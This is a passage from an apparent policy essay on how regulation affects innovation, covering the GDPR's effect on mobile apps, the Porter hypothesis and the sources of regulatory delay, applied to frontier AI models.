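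Conditions in AI are less favourable to a voluntary pause than they were in recombinant DNA research in 1974. Most of the scientists in that field worked at universities and depended on public grants, so the National Institutes of Health could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. The leading AI companies pay for their own research and already compete for customers.

### Mobile apps after the GDPR

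The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in 2018. It is one of the few large software regulations whose effect on new products economists have measured, though it isn't a safety rule in the sense used for AI models. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of existing apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

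The law did little to separate good apps from bad, so the loss may matter more than if it had removed only apps that almost nobody uses. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number that became successful fell by more than 40%. If 10 in every 100 new apps had succeeded before the law, about 53 would have appeared afterwards and fewer than 6 would have succeeded, leaving the success rate at about one in ten.

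Janßen and colleagues also used an economic model to estimate that, in the long run, the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. This measure of benefit excludes the value of privacy, and the remaining apps did become less intrusive.

The main doubt is whether the GDPR caused all of the change. It applied to any app that served Europeans, wherever the developer was, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare against. A change in the app store's policies or an already full market could also have reduced the number of new apps around the same time.

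The result probably applies more to small companies that build products with AI than to developers of frontier models. A person who makes a free app may give up if compliance takes a few weeks, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will hire lawyers. A fixed compliance cost could still reduce the number of companies that reach the frontier and compete with the leaders.

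### The Porter hypothesis

In the 1990s, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict but well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. A rule might draw managers' attention to waste they had overlooked, or push them to invent a cleaner and cheaper process. Economists now distinguish three versions of the Porter hypothesis:

- The weak version holds that a rule causes companies to innovate more, at least in the area it covers.
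- The strong version holds that the benefits of this innovation exceed the cost of complying, so that companies end up better off.
- The narrow version holds that flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it, encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

Suppose a pollution rule costs a factory $10 million, and its engineers respond by inventing a process that saves $4 million. The weak version is true of this factory, but the strong version is false. If the process saved $12 million, both would be true.

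*The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, a 2013 review by Ambec and colleagues, covered two decades of research on environmental regulation. It found fairly clear evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that regulation spurs innovation. Evidence for the strong version, that regulation makes firms more competitive, was mixed, with more support in recent studies. A later meta-analysis by Cohen and Tubb covered 103 publications on regulation and competitiveness. The most common result was no significant effect in either direction. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole regions or countries than in studies of individual firms and industries.

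Even the weak version offers only limited encouragement. Jaffe and Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but found little evidence that those industries patented more. A company may also take the researchers it needs from other projects. If 20 engineers move from making a product faster to making it cleaner, innovation increases in the regulated area, but the product improves more slowly.

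Critics of the strong version ask why a company would need a rule to adopt something profitable. A rule can help when managers have missed an opportunity, or when no company wants to pay for research that its rivals can copy. But rules probably cost companies money more often than they help in these ways, which may be why the average effect on competitiveness is so close to zero.

*Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* gives American manufacturing and British medicines as examples of regulation encouraging innovation, but notes that direct causes are hard to detect because innovation does not always respond immediately to a new rule. The British example is debatable. Grabowski and colleagues found that British drug research became much less productive in the 1960s and early 1970s, although it held up better than American research until about 1970.

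In AI, Anthropic's misuse classifiers fit the weak version, assuming Karnofsky is right that the company's own policy led it to build them. No AI rule has clearly met the strong version, which would require the rule to leave a developer with more capable or more profitable models than it would otherwise have had. That is a much harder test than finding a safety technique that also makes models more capable.

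### Why some rules cause more delay than others

Requiring approval before sale causes delay most directly, because a product has to wait even when nothing is wrong with it. Other rules can also have large effects. The GDPR required no approval, but the number of new apps still fell by half because many apps earned too little to justify the work. Frontier models earn so much that paperwork is unlikely to stop a release, but each day spent waiting for permission is expensive. An approval requirement, such as the one in the proposed MONITOR Act, would therefore probably delay frontier models much more than a disclosure law does.

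Unclear or changing standards add to the delay without necessarily making a product safer. The nuclear industry had to rebuild finished work, and the device makers in Stern's study waited while the FDA decided what to ask for. If a regulator publishes its tests early, companies can prepare while they are still training the model. But AI researchers don't yet agree on how to test for some dangerous abilities, and a regulator that settled on its tests too soon might have to keep using bad ones.

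A shortage of reviewers can cause long delays even if the standards stay the same. Suppose an agency can review six models a year and companies submit eight. The backlog grows by two each year, so after three years six models are waiting and a new application has to wait a year for its review to start. Raising the agency's capacity to eight would stop the backlog from growing, but the agency would need still more staff to clear it. The American user fees and the Chinese reform both suggest that this kind of delay is fairly easy to reduce.

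A rule's effect also depends on whether it requires a result or a method. Much of the extra cost of nuclear construction came from prescribed methods of checking and documenting the work. Reinforcing steel for a nuclear plant is the same material builders use elsewhere, but one estimate cited by IFP put quality control at 41% of the cost of a plant's structural steel. Anthropic's misuse standard required a level of protection but did not specify how to achieve it. The company could therefore replace its first filter with a much cheaper one, which a law prescribing the first filter would have prevented.

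Requiring a result rather than a method does not help much if the result is hard to prove. The 1962 amendments let companies develop any kind of drug as long as it worked, but proving that a drug worked took years of trials. A rule that a developer must show its model will never act against its users' intentions would also let the developer choose its methods, but it could delay a model indefinitely because there is no accepted test for that.
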